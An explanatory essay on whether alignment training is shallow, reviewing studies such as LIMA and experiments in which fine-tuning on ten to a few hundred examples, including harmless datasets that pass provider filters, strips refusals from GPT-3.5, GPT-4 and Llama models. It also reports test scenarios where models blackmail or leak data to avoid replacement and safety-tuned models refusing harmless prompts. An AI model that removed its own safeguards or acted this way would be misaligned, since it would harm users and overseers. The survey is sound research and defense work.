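# Why alignment that generalizes from little data may be equally easy to undo

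## The argument and its terms

A large language model is a program that writes by predicting one token, a word or piece of a word, after another. Billions of adjustable numbers, called weights, determine those predictions, and training adjusts these weights. Developers first train a model on an enormous amount of text, then train it again to serve as an assistant that answers questions helpfully and refuses harmful requests. The part of this later training that shapes the model's conduct is called alignment training. In 2023, two research groups found that very small amounts of training can greatly change a model's conduct, in opposite directions.

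In *LIMA*, Zhou, Liu and colleagues (2023) trained a model with 65 billion weights on 1,000 carefully chosen pairs of requests and answers. The model also responded well to kinds of requests that were not among the 1,000. In *Fine-Tuning Aligned Language Models Compromises Safety*, Qi, Zeng and colleagues (2023) took GPT-3.5 Turbo, which OpenAI had trained to refuse harmful requests, and removed most of that refusal by fine-tuning it on ten examples. This change also generalized, and the model complied with harmful requests quite unlike those in the ten examples.

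Alignment training may mostly pick out behavior the model already had and leave the underlying model largely unchanged. That would explain why a few examples can be enough to align a model and a few others enough to undo the alignment.

### How a model becomes an assistant

In pretraining, the first and longest stage, the developer adjusts the model's weights so that it gets better at predicting the next token in a very large corpus of text. The pretrained model can continue almost any kind of text, including a recipe, a legal brief or a racist rant. It does not reliably answer questions, and may follow one with a list of further questions instead.

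Post-training is all the training after pretraining that turns the model into an assistant. Most of it is fine-tuning, further training of an existing model on a comparatively small dataset. Customers can also fine-tune a finished assistant for their own purposes, and Qi and colleagues removed the refusals this way.

Zhou and colleagues used only instruction tuning, which is fine-tuning on examples of requests with good answers. The model learns to give the tokens of those answers a higher probability.

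In reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), people rate or compare answers instead of writing answers for the model to copy. Developers usually fit a second model to these judgments, then train the main model to give answers that the second model scores highly. The publisher Manning warns in a guide to its RLHF textbook that the second model is only a proxy for what people prefer, and that RLHF usually requires more data, computing and time than simple fine-tuning.

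Safety behavior is whatever a model does to avoid harm. Researchers most often measure it as the share of harmful requests the model refuses.

### Eliciting and teaching

Suppose a waiter in Montreal speaks French and English equally well. When a customer opens with "Bonjour", the waiter speaks French for the rest of the meal. One word is enough because the waiter already knows French. When the next customer says "Hello", the waiter switches back to English. A waiter who speaks no French would need years of lessons before being able to respond this way.

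*Excess Description Length of Learning Generalizable Predictors* (Donoway, Joren and colleagues, 2026) distinguishes between fine-tuning that elicits and fine-tuning that teaches in language models. Fine-tuning elicits when it brings out structure that the model already contains but does not readily show, and it teaches when it adds structure that the model lacked. A test given before fine-tuning may not distinguish the two cases, since a model with a hidden ability can score the same as a model without it. The cases differ in how much data the model needs.

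### The argument in five steps

1. A small tuning set carries little information.
2. A wide change in behavior that comes from little information must draw on structure already in the model.
3. The tuning therefore selected one behavior among several, and the old behavior remains available.
4. A similarly small set of other examples can select the old behavior again.
5. Easy removal is what researchers observe.

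The final step is to conclude that alignment is shallow. The reasoning is an inference to the best explanation rather than a proof, because it rests on which hypothesis would, if true, best explain what researchers have seen. The disputed points are step 3, that the old behavior remains available, and the final inference from "easily removed" to "shallow".

Step 1 is reasonably well supported if "little" refers to information rather than the number of examples. The 1,000 examples in *LIMA* came to about 750,000 tokens, a few megabytes of plain text, while the model's 65 billion weights, at two bytes each, fill about 130 gigabytes. *Operationalising the Superficial Alignment Hypothesis via Task Complexity* (Vergara-Browne, Patil and colleagues, 2026) offers a stricter measure. It defines the complexity of a task T at performance δ, written C(T_δ), as the length of the shortest program that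 reaches that performance. C(T_δ | θ) is the shortest length when the program can also use a model with weights θ. The difference, C(T_δ) − C(T_δ | θ), is the information the model contains about the task. Nobody can compute these minimum lengths exactly, but any working program sets an upper limit. Programs as small as 151 kilobytes adapted models of 3 to 32 billion weights to perform strongly on some of the tasks tested, which were mathematics, translation and instruction following but not safety behavior.

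Counting examples can mislead because a single example may rule out many possibilities. Donoway and colleagues imagine a learner choosing among a set of equally likely candidate rules. With 1,024 rules, its uncertainty is log₂ 1,024, or 10 bits. An example that fits only one rule removes all 10 bits, even if the answer is just yes or no. This works only if the right rule is already among the candidates, which is close to the claim in step 2 about pretrained models.

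Step 2 also has direct support. Emergent misalignment is broad bad behavior that appears after fine-tuning on a narrow set of bad examples. *Emergent Misalignment Is Not Magical* (2026) reports that its spread, which at first looked arbitrary, is predictable. Before the bad training, the researchers measured how far the model's internal activity on each test prompt lay from its average on the training prompts. In all twelve settings they tried, the model later behaved worse on prompts that were closer to that average. *Predicting Alignment Generalization with Value Representations* (2026) finds something similar for alignment training. The internal activity of a purely pretrained model helped to predict how training on one trait would carry over to others, and on average it was a better predictor than the activity of a model with more instruction-following training.

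Step 2 covers only small tuning sets, which limits the argument more than it may seem. With enough data, post-training may well teach the model something new. In *Revisiting the Superficial Alignment Hypothesis*, Raghavendra, Nath and Hendryx (2024) found that mathematics scores kept improving as examples were added. In *The Persona Selection Model*, Marks, Lindsey and Olah (2026) cite small models that seemed to learn difficult chess puzzles from scratch, and they call the extent to which post-training is only elicitation "very poorly understood". Commercial safety training also uses far more data than Step 2 covers. Qi and colleagues put it at thousands or millions of examples, while a hundred or fewer are enough to undo it. A defender of the argument can answer that most of those examples are redundant, since *LIMA*'s training set contained just 13 safety examples and the model still responded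 safely to 80% of 30 sensitive prompts. That result may not settle the question, because a critic can reply that the extra data had effects that counting refusals does not measure.

Step 3 is weaker, because a wide change made with little information does not guarantee that the previous state survives. "Erase the disk" is a very short instruction, but it destroys the disk's old contents. In the notation above, a short program may lead from the pretrained model to the new behavior while no short program leads from the tuned model back to the old one. Step 3 is plausible for language models because of separate evidence that internal features learned in pretraining mostly carry over into the finished assistant. But a short program must also still be able to restore the old behavior, and the survival of those features does not ensure that. Vergara-Browne and colleagues found that pretraining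 could make strong performance reachable only with programs of megabytes or gigabytes, and that post-training then cut the required length by several orders of magnitude. Post-training therefore changes how long a program each behavior requires, and it could in principle increase that length for some behaviors.

The final move, from easy removal to shallowness, joins two different quantities. Ease of reversal is how little data or training it takes to remove a behavior, so it concerns what happens when the weights change. Depth of disposition, in the sense that matters most here, is how far a tendency governs the model's reasoning and behavior while the weights stay as they are. Easy removal favors the shallow reading only so far as it is likelier on that reading than on its rival:

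P(easy removal | shallow) / P(easy removal | deep)

If fine-tuning on little data can overwrite deep tendencies as well as shallow ones, this ratio is close to one and the observation in step 5 is very weak evidence. The loss of safety may also have other causes. Qi and colleagues suggested that the milder loss after harmless fine-tuning may come from forgetting, or from a tension between being helpful and being harmless. Tests of behavior alone can't settle the matter, because Bakman, Yaldiz and colleagues (2026), in *Hair-Trigger Alignment*, built models that behave alike until one small update makes them behave differently.

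### Two accounts of what alignment training changes

According to the shallow-elicitation account, alignment training mostly selects among behaviors learned in pretraining and leaves the model largely unchanged. Its best-known precursor is the superficial alignment hypothesis of Zhou and colleagues, which says that alignment teaches format and style. The most radical version is what Marks and colleagues describe as "fine-tuning = conditioning", in which a pretrained model has implicit guesses, each with some weight, about what sort of author produced the text it is given. Each training example adds weight to the guesses that would have predicted it and takes weight from the others. Contrary examples are further evidence and shift the weights back, so reversal needs no special explanation.

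Marks and colleagues consider that version somewhat too strong for the evidence. Qi, Panda and colleagues (2024) propose a more specific one in *Safety Alignment Should Be Made More Than Just a Few Tokens Deep*. They argue that safety training mainly changes the first few tokens of a response, enough to produce an "I cannot". Once a response has begun to comply, the harmful continuation is about as probable as it was before the training. The account's main appeal is that a single mechanism explains why alignment generalizes so widely, why it is so easy to remove, and why certain prompts get around it.

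The dispositional-change account holds that alignment training alters broad tendencies that guide the model in many situations. *Predicting how model propensities generalize out of distribution* (2026) discusses propensities, which are stable behavioral dispositions such as flattery or power-seeking. A supporter of this account can accept that the raw material for these dispositions came from pretraining. Marks and colleagues propose that pretraining equips a model to simulate many characters and that post-training selects and refines one of them, the Assistant. But a character is a bundle of dispositions, so if training selects an honest one, its honesty may shape the model's behavior in situations the training never covered. The alignment would then be deep even though training had selected a character the model could already simulate.

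Some of the evidence is hard to explain if training changes only the opening words of a reply. In *Teaching Claude Why*, Kutasov, Jermyn and colleagues (2026) at the AI developer Anthropic trained the company's model, Claude, on conversations in which a user faces an ethical dilemma and Claude gives advice. Misconduct then fell sharply in a different kind of test, where Claude itself acts through software tools and has an opportunity for blackmail or sabotage. Three million tokens of the advice conversations reduced misconduct as much as roughly 85 million tokens of scenarios built to resemble the tests.

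Marks and colleagues also found that post-training had changed what Claude Sonnet 4.5 wrote even outside the assistant's part of the conversation. They had the model continue an unfinished message from a user who is flipping a coin to decide between a harmless probability problem and a request for help poisoning a city's water. The model continued with the harmless outcome 88% of the time and the harmful one 1% of the time. Across many variants of the test, the underlying pretrained model typically gave the two outcomes about even odds.

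### What each account predicts

The shallow-elicitation account predicts that alignment training leaves most of a model's representations unchanged and its means of producing the old behavior intact, with the differences concentrated in a few places, such as the start of a response. The dispositional-change account predicts changes further upstream, in whatever the model uses to assess a situation before it responds, with effects across many tasks. The size of the change is weak evidence for either account, because even a small change could have large effects if much else depends on the altered part, so researchers have to find out what that part controls. Both accounts may be partly right. *Extracting and Understanding the Superficial Knowledge in Alignment* (2025) finds that shallow changes to the choice of tokens make up much of alignment, especially for safety, but "not the whole story".

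Realignment means training safety behavior back into a model after someone has removed it. If each stage of training only selects among options the model already has, realignment should take little training, about as much as aligning a fresh pretrained model with a well-chosen small dataset. On the dispositional-change account, harmful training may have destroyed the disposition, and rebuilding it would then take about as much training as it did originally. Or harmful training may have only suppressed the disposition, and good behavior should then return faster than a pretrained model could first acquire it. *Alignment Dynamics in LLM Fine-Tuning* (2026) notes that earlier work had already restored models rapidly after malicious fine-tuning. Rapid recovery alone fits both accounts, so a test between them should compare how quickly the damaged model and a pretrained one learn from the same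 data.

The accounts also make different predictions about training designed to last. If post-training can only select from what pretraining produced, refining it should add limited resistance, and durable alignment should require changes to pretraining. Li, Tang and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond Safe Data*, worry that alignment done only in post-training may stay shallow and fragile, so they insert safety judgments into the pretraining text. Qi, Panda and colleagues are more hopeful about post-training and treat shallowness as a fault of present methods that better examples can partly repair. On the dispositional-change account, training that conveys reasons and character should generalize further than drilling in refusals. Its supporters would probably also expect the result to survive more subsequent training, but this doesn't follow, because a disposition might affect all of a model's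 conduct and still be undone by a handful of hostile examples.

### Why the question matters to developers

When a test exposes bad behavior, a developer trains the model against that behavior and runs the test again. A better score may not mean that the model's tendencies have improved, because the training may only have selected a different response to situations like those in the test. In that case, the score is weak evidence of how the model will behave in other situations or after a customer fine-tunes it.

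Anthropic trained Claude Sonnet 4.5 on scenarios resembling the company's blackmail test, and the model's blackmail rate was near zero. In situations far from that training, it still misbehaved much more often than Claude Opus 4.5, which had no such training. Kutasov and colleagues consider this sort of training risky because it makes misalignment harder to detect without reducing it much.

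## Tuning experiments: how far small sets of examples reach

Step 2 of the argument starts from the observation that a limited set of examples can change a model's behavior far beyond the cases those examples cover. Before *LIMA*, researchers had seen this with much larger sets.

In *Finetuned Language Models Are Zero-Shot Learners*, Wei, Bosma and colleagues at Google (2021) tuned a model with 137 billion weights on about 60 existing datasets rephrased as instructions. They grouped the datasets by type of task, such as translation or judging whether one sentence follows from another. To test a type, they left all its datasets out of the training. The tuned model, FLAN, did better on the omitted types than the untuned model. But in versions with 8 billion weights or fewer, the same tuning worsened performance on unfamiliar tasks.

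OpenAI's InstructGPT, an early model trained with RLHF, showed the same breadth across languages. Ouyang, Wu and colleagues (2022), in *Training Language Models to Follow Instructions with Human Feedback*, used tuning data that was more than 96% English. Their model still often followed instructions in other languages and answered questions about code, although it sometimes replied in English to a request in another language. Its pretraining data had included those languages, and it apparently did not need to learn to follow instructions separately in each one. However, InstructGPT's training used tens of thousands of prompts, so the result does not show how small a tuning set could be.

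### LIMA and its critics

Zhou and colleagues proposed the superficial alignment hypothesis, which holds that a model gains nearly all its knowledge and abilities in pretraining, while alignment teaches it which "subdistribution of formats" to use when talking with people. A subdistribution is a part of everything the model might write, such as forum quarrels or repair manuals. On this view, alignment picks out the part in which a helpful assistant answers. If they are right, a rather small set of examples should be enough to align a model, and their experiment tested this prediction. Success would support the hypothesis but not prove it, because a model that learns quickly might also learn something new from a small set.

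The researchers took 750 of their 1,000 examples from highly rated answers on Stack Exchange, wikiHow articles and stories from a writing forum on Reddit. They wrote 200 more themselves and adapted the last 50 from an existing collection. The requests varied widely, but the answers all had the tone of a helpful assistant.

The main test of the tuned model, LIMA, used 300 new prompts, 230 from the researchers and 70 from Reddit. For each prompt, crowd workers compared LIMA's answer with a rival model's and either chose the better one or marked neither as significantly better. LIMA won or tied in 43% of the comparisons with GPT-4, then the strongest model available, 58% of those with Google's Bard, and 65% of those with DaVinci003, which OpenAI had trained with RLHF.

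The 43% combines wins with ties. In an online post titled *MetaAI*, a critic split it into 18% wins and 25% ties, against 57% losses. The critic then estimated that if workers had been forced to choose, LIMA would have won about 29% of comparisons and GPT-4 about 71%. This estimate assumes that preferences follow a bell curve and that workers called a tie whenever their preference was weak. Leaving out the ties instead gives 24% to 76%. Zhou and colleagues' statement that so few examples are "enough to compete with the state of the art" looks generous by either measure.

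GPT-4 also differed from LIMA in its pretraining, so comparing the two is not a clean test of how much tuning data a model needs. In a better test, Zhou and colleagues tuned the same pretrained model on Alpaca, a set of 52,000 examples generated by an OpenAI model. LIMA beat this model in 53% of comparisons and lost in 26%. But the two datasets differed in quality as well as size. In separate tests on a smaller model, filtering the examples for quality raised ChatGPT's ratings of the answers by half a point on a six-point scale, while using up to 16 times as many examples from the same source did not raise them.

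LIMA's reach is harder to judge because most of the test prompts resembled its training examples. Zhou and colleagues graded answers to 50 prompts by hand, and 43 of those prompts had a training example with a related format. They rated half of the 50 answers excellent and 12% failures. On 20 prompts without a related training example, they rated 45% excellent and 20% failures, a modest drop in quality in a very small sample.

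LIMA was first trained only on single exchanges, and in 6 of 10 test conversations it went wrong within three turns. After the researchers added 30 conversations to the training set, failures fell from 15 in 42 turns to 1 in 46. Thirty conversations are unlikely to have taught the model how conversation works, so this is good evidence that they brought out an ability it already had.

The critic also objected that Zhou and colleagues had run no standard benchmarks. Some readers replied that these benchmarks mostly measured capability and that test questions often leak into training data. It is harder to answer the complaint that the researchers never gave their 30 sensitive prompts to the rival models, which leaves nothing to compare with LIMA's 80% rate of safe responses. LIMA responded safely to only 6 of the 10 prompts with malicious intent, and it was more likely to fail when the malice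 was implicit. For instance, when a user planned to slip something into a neighbor's dog's food to quiet it, LIMA recommended a drug.

### A few hundred safety examples

In *Safety-Tuned LLaMAs*, Bianchi, Suzgun and colleagues (2023) tested sets larger than thirteen examples. They started with a pretrained model tuned only to be helpful, and 44 of its first 50 answers to malicious instructions were unsafe. They then mixed between 100 and 2,000 safety examples into 20,000 ordinary ones. Each safety example paired a harmful request with a safe answer, usually a refusal, written by GPT-3.5 Turbo.

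Harmfulness began to fall with the first 100 examples, and 500 to 1,000 reduced it substantially. Scores on general benchmarks hardly changed. Harmfulness also fell on test sets from other sources, including those with requests for hate speech and for false advice about physical safety.

Bianchi and colleagues found that even the version of the model tuned without safety examples tended to disagree with a hateful claim when asked for its opinion, but complied when told to argue for the claim. The safety examples may have taught the model to apply to commands a judgment it already expressed when answering questions.

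Two other results show how closely the new behavior could follow the wording of the examples. The researchers trained some models on harmful questions, such as how to break into a house, and others on the same requests phrased as commands, such as "write a guide to breaking into a house". The models trained only on questions complied more often with harmful commands. After training on 2,000 safety examples, the model was also overcautious on more than half of 50 harmless prompts that sounded dangerous, such as a question about where to "shoot a photo". A model that had learned why burglary is harmful should treat the question and the command alike, and should answer the question about photography. Both results therefore favor the shallow reading, though not decisively. Bianchi and colleagues suspect that the overcaution arose partly because the training set had too few harmless prompts that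 sound dangerous, which would be a fault of the data rather than a limit of tuning.

### Across languages

Later work made InstructGPT's multilingual result more precise. In *Multilingual Instruction Tuning With Just a Pinch of Multilinguality*, Shaham, Herzig and colleagues (2024) included 40 non-English examples in an otherwise English tuning set. The model became much better at following instructions in those languages, and also in languages absent from the tuning set.

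In *Preference Tuning for Toxicity Mitigation Generalizes Across Languages*, Li, Yong and Bach (2024) trained models to prefer the less toxic of two continuations, using only English examples. In one multilingual model, the chance of a toxic continuation across 17 languages fell from 46.8% to 3.9%.

Features shared across languages, if the model learned them in pretraining, would explain this transfer, because adjusting them in English would adjust them in other languages too. The transfer also counts against the crudest form of the shallow account, in which tuning only makes certain English phrases more likely, because that could not lower toxicity in 17 languages. Shared features would also let damage spread, and the loss of safety does cross languages.

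### Following instructions without instruction tuning

If tuning only selects a way of answering, a prompt might be able to select it too. In *The Unlocking Spell on Base LLMs*, Lin, Ravichander and colleagues (2023) put the same text before every request to pretrained models, without changing the models' weights. The text in their method, URIAL, consists of a short description of a helpful assistant and as few as three sample exchanges. With strong pretrained models, the answers came close to those of tuned versions and sometimes matched them.

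Hewitt, Liu and colleagues (2024), in *Instruction Following without Instruction Tuning*, trained models on answers alone, with no requests attached, and the models still learned to respond to requests. Training on a single task had a similar effect. A model trained only to write poems would also produce a recipe on request. Three hand-written rules were also enough to make a pretrained model follow instructions. One gradually raised the probability of ending the answer, another penalized repetition, and the third shifted the probabilities of 15 words.

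The case for elicitation is very strong for instruction following, because URIAL brings out the behavior with a prompt and no training. This doesn't show what tuning does to the weights, since a prompt and a training run could produce the same behavior in different ways. It is also weaker evidence about safety, because a refusal, unlike an answer to a recipe request, has to hold up when the user wants something else.

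### Task complexity

The number of examples is a rough measure of how much a model still had to learn. Vergara-Browne and colleagues replace it with C(T_δ | θ), the length of the shortest program that performs well enough with the model's help. To estimate this length, they first have to say what counts as performance. A task consists of inputs x, a probability for each input, and a rule S that scores the answers. For school mathematics, S gives 1 for a correct answer and 0 for a wrong one. The score of a program P is its average over the inputs:

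score(P) = E[S(x, P(x))]

A program with a score of 0.7 solves 70% of the problems, and C(T_70% | θ) is the length of the shortest such program.

The researchers then built many programs that adapt a model to the task. Some contain training examples and fine-tune the model on them before it answers. Others contain an adapter, a small set of weights added to the model. The rest contain only a prompt, as URIAL does. A program's length is the size of its code plus the size of the examples, adapter or prompt it contains.

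The model helps to compress the examples and prompts. If it gives a token probability p, storing that token takes about −log₂ p bits, so a token with probability one half takes one bit and a token with probability one in a thousand takes about ten. An example that the model could almost have written itself therefore adds very little to the length, as it should, because it contains little new information.

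Each program has a length and a score, and the best combinations form a curve. The superficial alignment hypothesis is then the claim that many tasks that would need a long program from scratch need only a short one if the program can use a pretrained model. Vergara-Browne and colleagues set no threshold for "short" because they see no principled way to choose one.

Before adaptation, the three pretrained models solved between 2.6% and 29.6% of a set of school mathematics problems. A program of 4,358 bits (about 545 bytes) raised the largest model's score to 72.2%. A program of 151 kilobytes raised it to 78.4%, and much larger programs added little.

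Post-training shortened the programs further. A pretrained model with 7 billion weights needed about 625 kilobytes to reach its best mathematics score and about 3 megabytes to reach its best score for following instructions. The post-trained version scored higher, and anything beyond about 1.25 kilobytes made almost no difference to its scores. In these terms, bringing out an ability means making it reachable with far less information. But the post-training data included practice material for both tests, so post-training may also have taught the model something new.

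Finding a short program may also take a large training set. Vergara-Browne and colleagues count the length of the finished program, not the work of finding it, and they trained their mathematics adapters on a set of 395,000 examples. The 151 kilobytes measure only how compactly a program can describe the change.

### Where more examples keep helping

Raghavendra and colleagues measured the effect of more data directly. They tuned models from three families on growing numbers of examples in mathematics, programming, instruction following and questions that require several steps of reasoning. Accuracy P rose with the number of examples D roughly as a power law:

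P ∝ D^(1/b)

Here b is a constant that differs between models and tasks. Each doubling of the data multiplies accuracy by the same factor, 2^(1/b). Accuracy cannot exceed 100%, so the curve must eventually flatten, but within the tested range it had not done so after a few hundred examples, although the superficial alignment hypothesis might suggest that it would.

To find out what was improving, the researchers had GPT-4o sort the wrong answers by type of error. Formatting and style mistakes had largely stopped falling after 100 examples. Reasoning mistakes kept falling as the training set grew, and they tracked the total number of errors more closely.

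They also used this finding to question *LIMA*'s method of evaluation. They compared a model trained on LIMA's 1,000 examples with one trained on 1,000 mathematics examples. The first solved 14.7% of the test problems and the second 46.5%. Yet when GPT-4o compared their answers, using the instructions Zhou and colleagues had given their judges, it chose the first model's answer 84.4% of the time and the second's 0.24%. Its choices did agree with accuracy on the multi-step questions, so such comparisons have some value. But they can favor an answer because it sounds like a good assistant's, which is the quality that, according to the hypothesis, a small set of examples can teach.

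Vergara-Browne and colleagues reply that the disagreement is partly about which performance level to target. Their measure includes that level, δ, so a few hundred bytes can be enough to reach 72% while a much higher score needs far more. Both findings can be true, and the extent to which the hypothesis holds depends on the target.

Continued improvement also doesn't prove that tuning teaches new abilities. Raghavendra and colleagues allow that models may be learning to apply their reasoning more effectively, which would be elicitation that needs a lot of data. One of their results suggests this. They wrote questions about 100 news events from after a model's pretraining. The model answered 8% of the direct questions correctly before tuning, and 32% after tuning on multi-step questions. The tuning questions contained no news from after pretraining, so the gain must have come from better use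 of what the model already had, including better guesses.

How well a small set of examples can teach safety behavior depends largely on whether that behavior is more like format or more like reasoning. A few hundred examples can teach a model the recognizable style of a refusal, but detecting harm in an innocent-sounding request takes judgment. LIMA, whose training set included 13 safety examples, did worst on such requests.

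### When the same examples teach different lessons

*MetaAI* also raises a theoretical objection to LIMA. A small set of good answers fits a helpful character, but it fits equally well a deceptive character who behaves until some trigger appears, so the examples alone do not determine what a model will learn from them.

Li, Wichers and colleagues (2026) showed experimentally in *Model Spec Midtraining* how much the effect of fine-tuning depends on the training that precedes it. Between pretraining and fine-tuning, they trained a model on synthetic documents that discuss a model spec, a developer's description of how a model should behave and, often, why.

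The simplest experiment used two copies of the same pretrained model. One trained on documents that attributed certain cheese preferences to a love of affordable things, and the other on documents that attributed the same preferences to a fondness for American culture. Both were then fine-tuned on the same conversations expressing those preferences, such as liking cream cheese better than Brie. Afterward, the first copy favored cheaper options in art, transport and fashion, while the second took more pro-American positions on economic and cultural questions. Copies trained only on the documents showed these values less strongly, so the fine-tuning contributed to the effect.

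This is some of the clearest support for step 2. Nothing in the cheese conversations indicated which value to adopt, so the direction in which the models generalized must have come from structure already in the weights. But here the researchers had added that structure shortly before. A small tuning set can have a wide effect because of extensive earlier training, which need not be ordinary pretraining.

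The method also worked on more serious behavior. Li, Wichers and colleagues tested models as email agents that discover they are about to be replaced and could prevent it by doing harm, such as leaking company data. The fine-tuning used only single conversational exchanges, with no tools and no such temptations. Together with the spec documents, this fine-tuning cut the rate of harmful actions from 68% to 5% in one model and from 54% to 7% in another. Without the documents, fine-tuning on conversations that included written-out reasoning left the rates at 48% and 14%.

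Models trained on the documents needed between a tenth and a sixtieth of the fine-tuning data to do as well as models that weren't. The documents came to 41 million tokens, about 55 times the size of LIMA's training set. With enough fine-tuning on written-out reasoning, however, one model reached almost the same low rate without them.

The content of the documents also mattered. One model trained on a spec that listed rules without explaining them reinterpreted its safety rules to justify a harmful act in 20% of cases. Explaining the values behind the rules lowered this rate to 2%, while adding more detailed rules lowered it only to 12%. A supporter of the dispositional-change account would expect this, since reasons can apply in situations that no rule mentions.

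### Training that transfers and training that does not

Kutasov and colleagues began their research on Claude with the problem that its safety training did not generalize well enough. Nearly all of that training for the Claude 4 models consisted of conversations without software tools. This had been enough for models that mostly chatted, but it did not carry over well to tests in which Claude acted through tools and could resort to blackmail. The researchers think that in situations the safety training did not cover, the model fell back on expectations from pretraining, including stories in which AI systems behave badly. They found that Claude Sonnet 4 misbehaved considerably more in one of the tool-use tests when the AI in the scenario had a name other than Claude.

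They first tried to reduce misconduct by training on scenarios resembling the tests, using about 10,000 transcripts (some 30 million tokens) in which the assistant never misbehaved. The average rate of misconduct fell only from 22% to 15%. They then generated new responses under an instruction to think carefully about ethics, and removed the instruction before training. The assistant behaved just as well in these transcripts as in the earlier ones, but was more likely to explain its values. Training on them reduced the rate to about 3%.

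The actions in the two sets were equally good, so the difference must lie in how the responses presented them. This is hard to explain if the examples merely indicate which behavior to select. A defender of this view could answer that visible reasoning signals more clearly which character the model should play.

But the gain did not carry over to separate automated audits, where the much smaller set of advice conversations produced the best overall result. That set's success depended heavily on its quality. In the last step of preparing it, Claude rewrote each response to fit its constitution, the document in which Anthropic describes the character and values it wants Claude to have. Without that step, the misconduct rate in the original tests was 19% instead of about 1%.

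Other training material that looked nothing like the tests also helped. Kutasov and colleagues trained a model on documents about the constitution and fictional stories of AI systems behaving well, and its blackmail rate fell from 65% to 19%. They also added descriptions of tools that the model had no reason to use to ordinary safety conversations, and the model improved faster on the tests. The model may have partly tied its good conduct to the format of a plain conversation, because unused tools should make no difference if safety training instills general principles.

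Anthropic's later experience suggests that such narrowness is common. Lindsey (2026), in *Interpretability team priorities update*, writes that alignment training "often generalizes poorly" and that efforts to shape Claude's character often change its behavior only in narrow contexts. Lindsey gives no measured rate, but the team studies Anthropic's own models. If this judgment is right, small tuning sets do have wide effects, but only in some cases. Step 2 applies only to those cases, because a narrow change gives much less reason to think that the model already contained what the training brought out.

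## Removal experiments: how few examples undo safety behavior

In late 2023, three groups of researchers tested how much fine-tuning it takes to make a finished assistant stop refusing harmful requests. Each group measured how often the assistant complied with such requests, fine-tuned it on a small set of examples, and measured again on requests outside that set.

Qi and colleagues tested models on 330 requests from 11 categories that OpenAI and Meta prohibit, and GPT-4 rated the harmfulness of each answer from 1 to 5. Fine-tuning GPT-3.5 Turbo on ten examples raised the share of answers rated 5 from 1.8% to 88.8%. In Llama-2-7b-Chat, a Meta model whose weights anyone can download, ten examples raised it from 0.3% to 50.0%, and fifty raised it to 80.3%. Qi and colleagues inferred that the safety training of the time made only "relatively surface-level changes", an early statement of the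 shallow reading.

In *Shadow Alignment*, Yang, Wang and colleagues (2023) tuned eight open models from five organizations on 100 examples. They tested the models with 200 requests from three categories of harm that the examples did not cover. The models gave harmful answers to between 0% and 25.5% of these requests before tuning, and to between 98% and 99.5% afterward. For the larger of two Llama 2 models, 50 examples were enough to raise the rate of harmful answers to 93%.

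Fine-tuning also removed most of GPT-4's refusals. Zhan, Fang and colleagues (2023), in *Removing RLHF Protections in GPT-4 via Fine-Tuning*, tuned it on 340 examples through OpenAI's own service, and its compliance with 59 test requests rose from 6.8% to 94.9%. The tuned model at first refused six of the 16 more complex requests the researchers tried. It complied with those six over a longer conversation, while the original GPT-4 kept refusing.

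### Newer models and provider safeguards

Later work has not reversed these findings. In 2026, Microsoft researchers found that training on a single prompt weakened safety behavior across fifteen open models, according to the news site TechInformed.

In *Understanding the Effects of Safety Unalignment on Large Language Models*, Halloran (2026) fine-tuned six open models, all newer than Llama 2, and all six then refused fewer harmful requests. Llama-3.1-8B's refusal rate fell from 98.4% to 24.9%, and Qwen2.5-14B's fell from 80.5% to 50.8%. The fine-tuned models still refused more often than those in Yang and colleagues' experiment, but the training and tests were different, so this doesn't show that newer models resist such fine-tuning better.

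Three of Halloran's models write out their reasoning before they answer, and they refused less than their ordinary counterparts even before the fine-tuning. But *What Matters For Safety Alignment?* (2026), a comparison of 32 recent open models, ranks three models with built-in reasoning as the safest. Distillation, which trains one model on the outputs of another, may explain the difference. The comparison links distillation to weaker safety, and Halloran's two least cautious models were both distilled. The comparison tested models only as their developers released them, so it did not measure how well their safety behavior survives further training.

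A company that keeps its model's weights private can inspect the examples customers submit for fine-tuning. In 2023, OpenAI's checks stopped none of Qi and colleagues' examples. After Zhan and colleagues reported their results, OpenAI began to filter some harmful prompts, but Zhan's team's training examples still passed. *Exploiting Novel GPT-4 APIs* (2023) reports that OpenAI's filter blocked harmful datasets for GPT-4. But harmless datasets passed, and fine-tuning on them raised the model's average harmfulness score from 1.07 to 4.6 out of 5.

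*LLMs Can Unlearn Refusal with Only 1,000 Benign Samples* (2026) reports a similar weakness in three commercial models, despite their providers' moderation. Halloran also cites earlier work that cut refusals in GPT-4o, a later OpenAI model, by as much as 95.8% on standard tests. Filters have made the most direct kind of removal harder but have not prevented removal altogether. None of these studies covers the strongest models of late 2026, so it is unclear how easily those would lose their safety behavior.

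### Loss that nobody intended

We may learn little about how deep a behavior goes by deliberately removing it, because fine-tuning on examples chosen to defeat it may be powerful enough to destroy it however deep it is.

Fine-tuning on harmless data tests this objection, because the training doesn't target the safety behavior. Qi and colleagues trained models for one pass on an ordinary instruction-tuning dataset. The share of most-harmful answers rose from 5.5% to 31.8% in GPT-3.5 Turbo and from 0.3% to 16.1% in Llama-2-7b-Chat. Strong optimization against the safety behavior therefore can't fully explain its loss.

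In both models, and with every harmless dataset, refusal weakened most for requests about malware, fraud, economic harm and political campaigning. If refusal depended on a single mechanism, we would expect it to weaken about equally across all categories. Qi and colleagues suggest that the original safety data may have covered some categories better than others, or that the pretraining text was uneven.

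Guo, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *When Safety Routing Breaks*, found a much larger loss. After training on 100 harmless examples, Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct gave unsafe answers to 75.4% of harmful requests, up from 6.2%. Extra safety training beforehand did little to prevent this, even though it had reduced unsafe answers to 0%. Training on the same 100 harmless examples raised the rate from 0% to 85.7% in a copy of the model given 256 additional safety examples, and from 0% to 59.6% in a copy given about 10,000.

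The training settings probably explain part of the gap between the two studies. Guo and colleagues used a higher learning rate, which makes each adjustment to the weights larger. They also used smaller batches and five passes through the data instead of one. Qi and colleagues had already found that higher learning rates and smaller batches generally made the loss of safety behavior worse. When Guo and colleagues switched to LoRA, a method that freezes the original weights and trains only a small adapter, the rate was 2.4% after 100 examples and 44.8% after 5,000.

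Some earlier researchers had attributed the loss of safety behavior after training on harmless datasets to a few unusual examples that happen to push the weights in the opposite direction from safety training. Guo and colleagues tested this by training on the 100 examples that conflicted least with safety by one measure. The rate of unsafe answers still reached 52.7%, compared with 76.2% for a random selection. Conflicting examples therefore make the loss of safety behavior worse, but it also happens without them.

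Llama's general abilities declined too. Its score on MMLU, a broad test of knowledge with four options per question, fell from 68.6% to 55.0% after 100 examples and to 28.0% after 5,000, close to the 25% expected from guessing. The training may therefore have weakened Llama's refusals as part of broader damage. The result for Qwen2.5-7B is easier to interpret because its unsafe answers rose from 7.3% to 63.6% after 100 examples while its MMLU score fell by less than five points.

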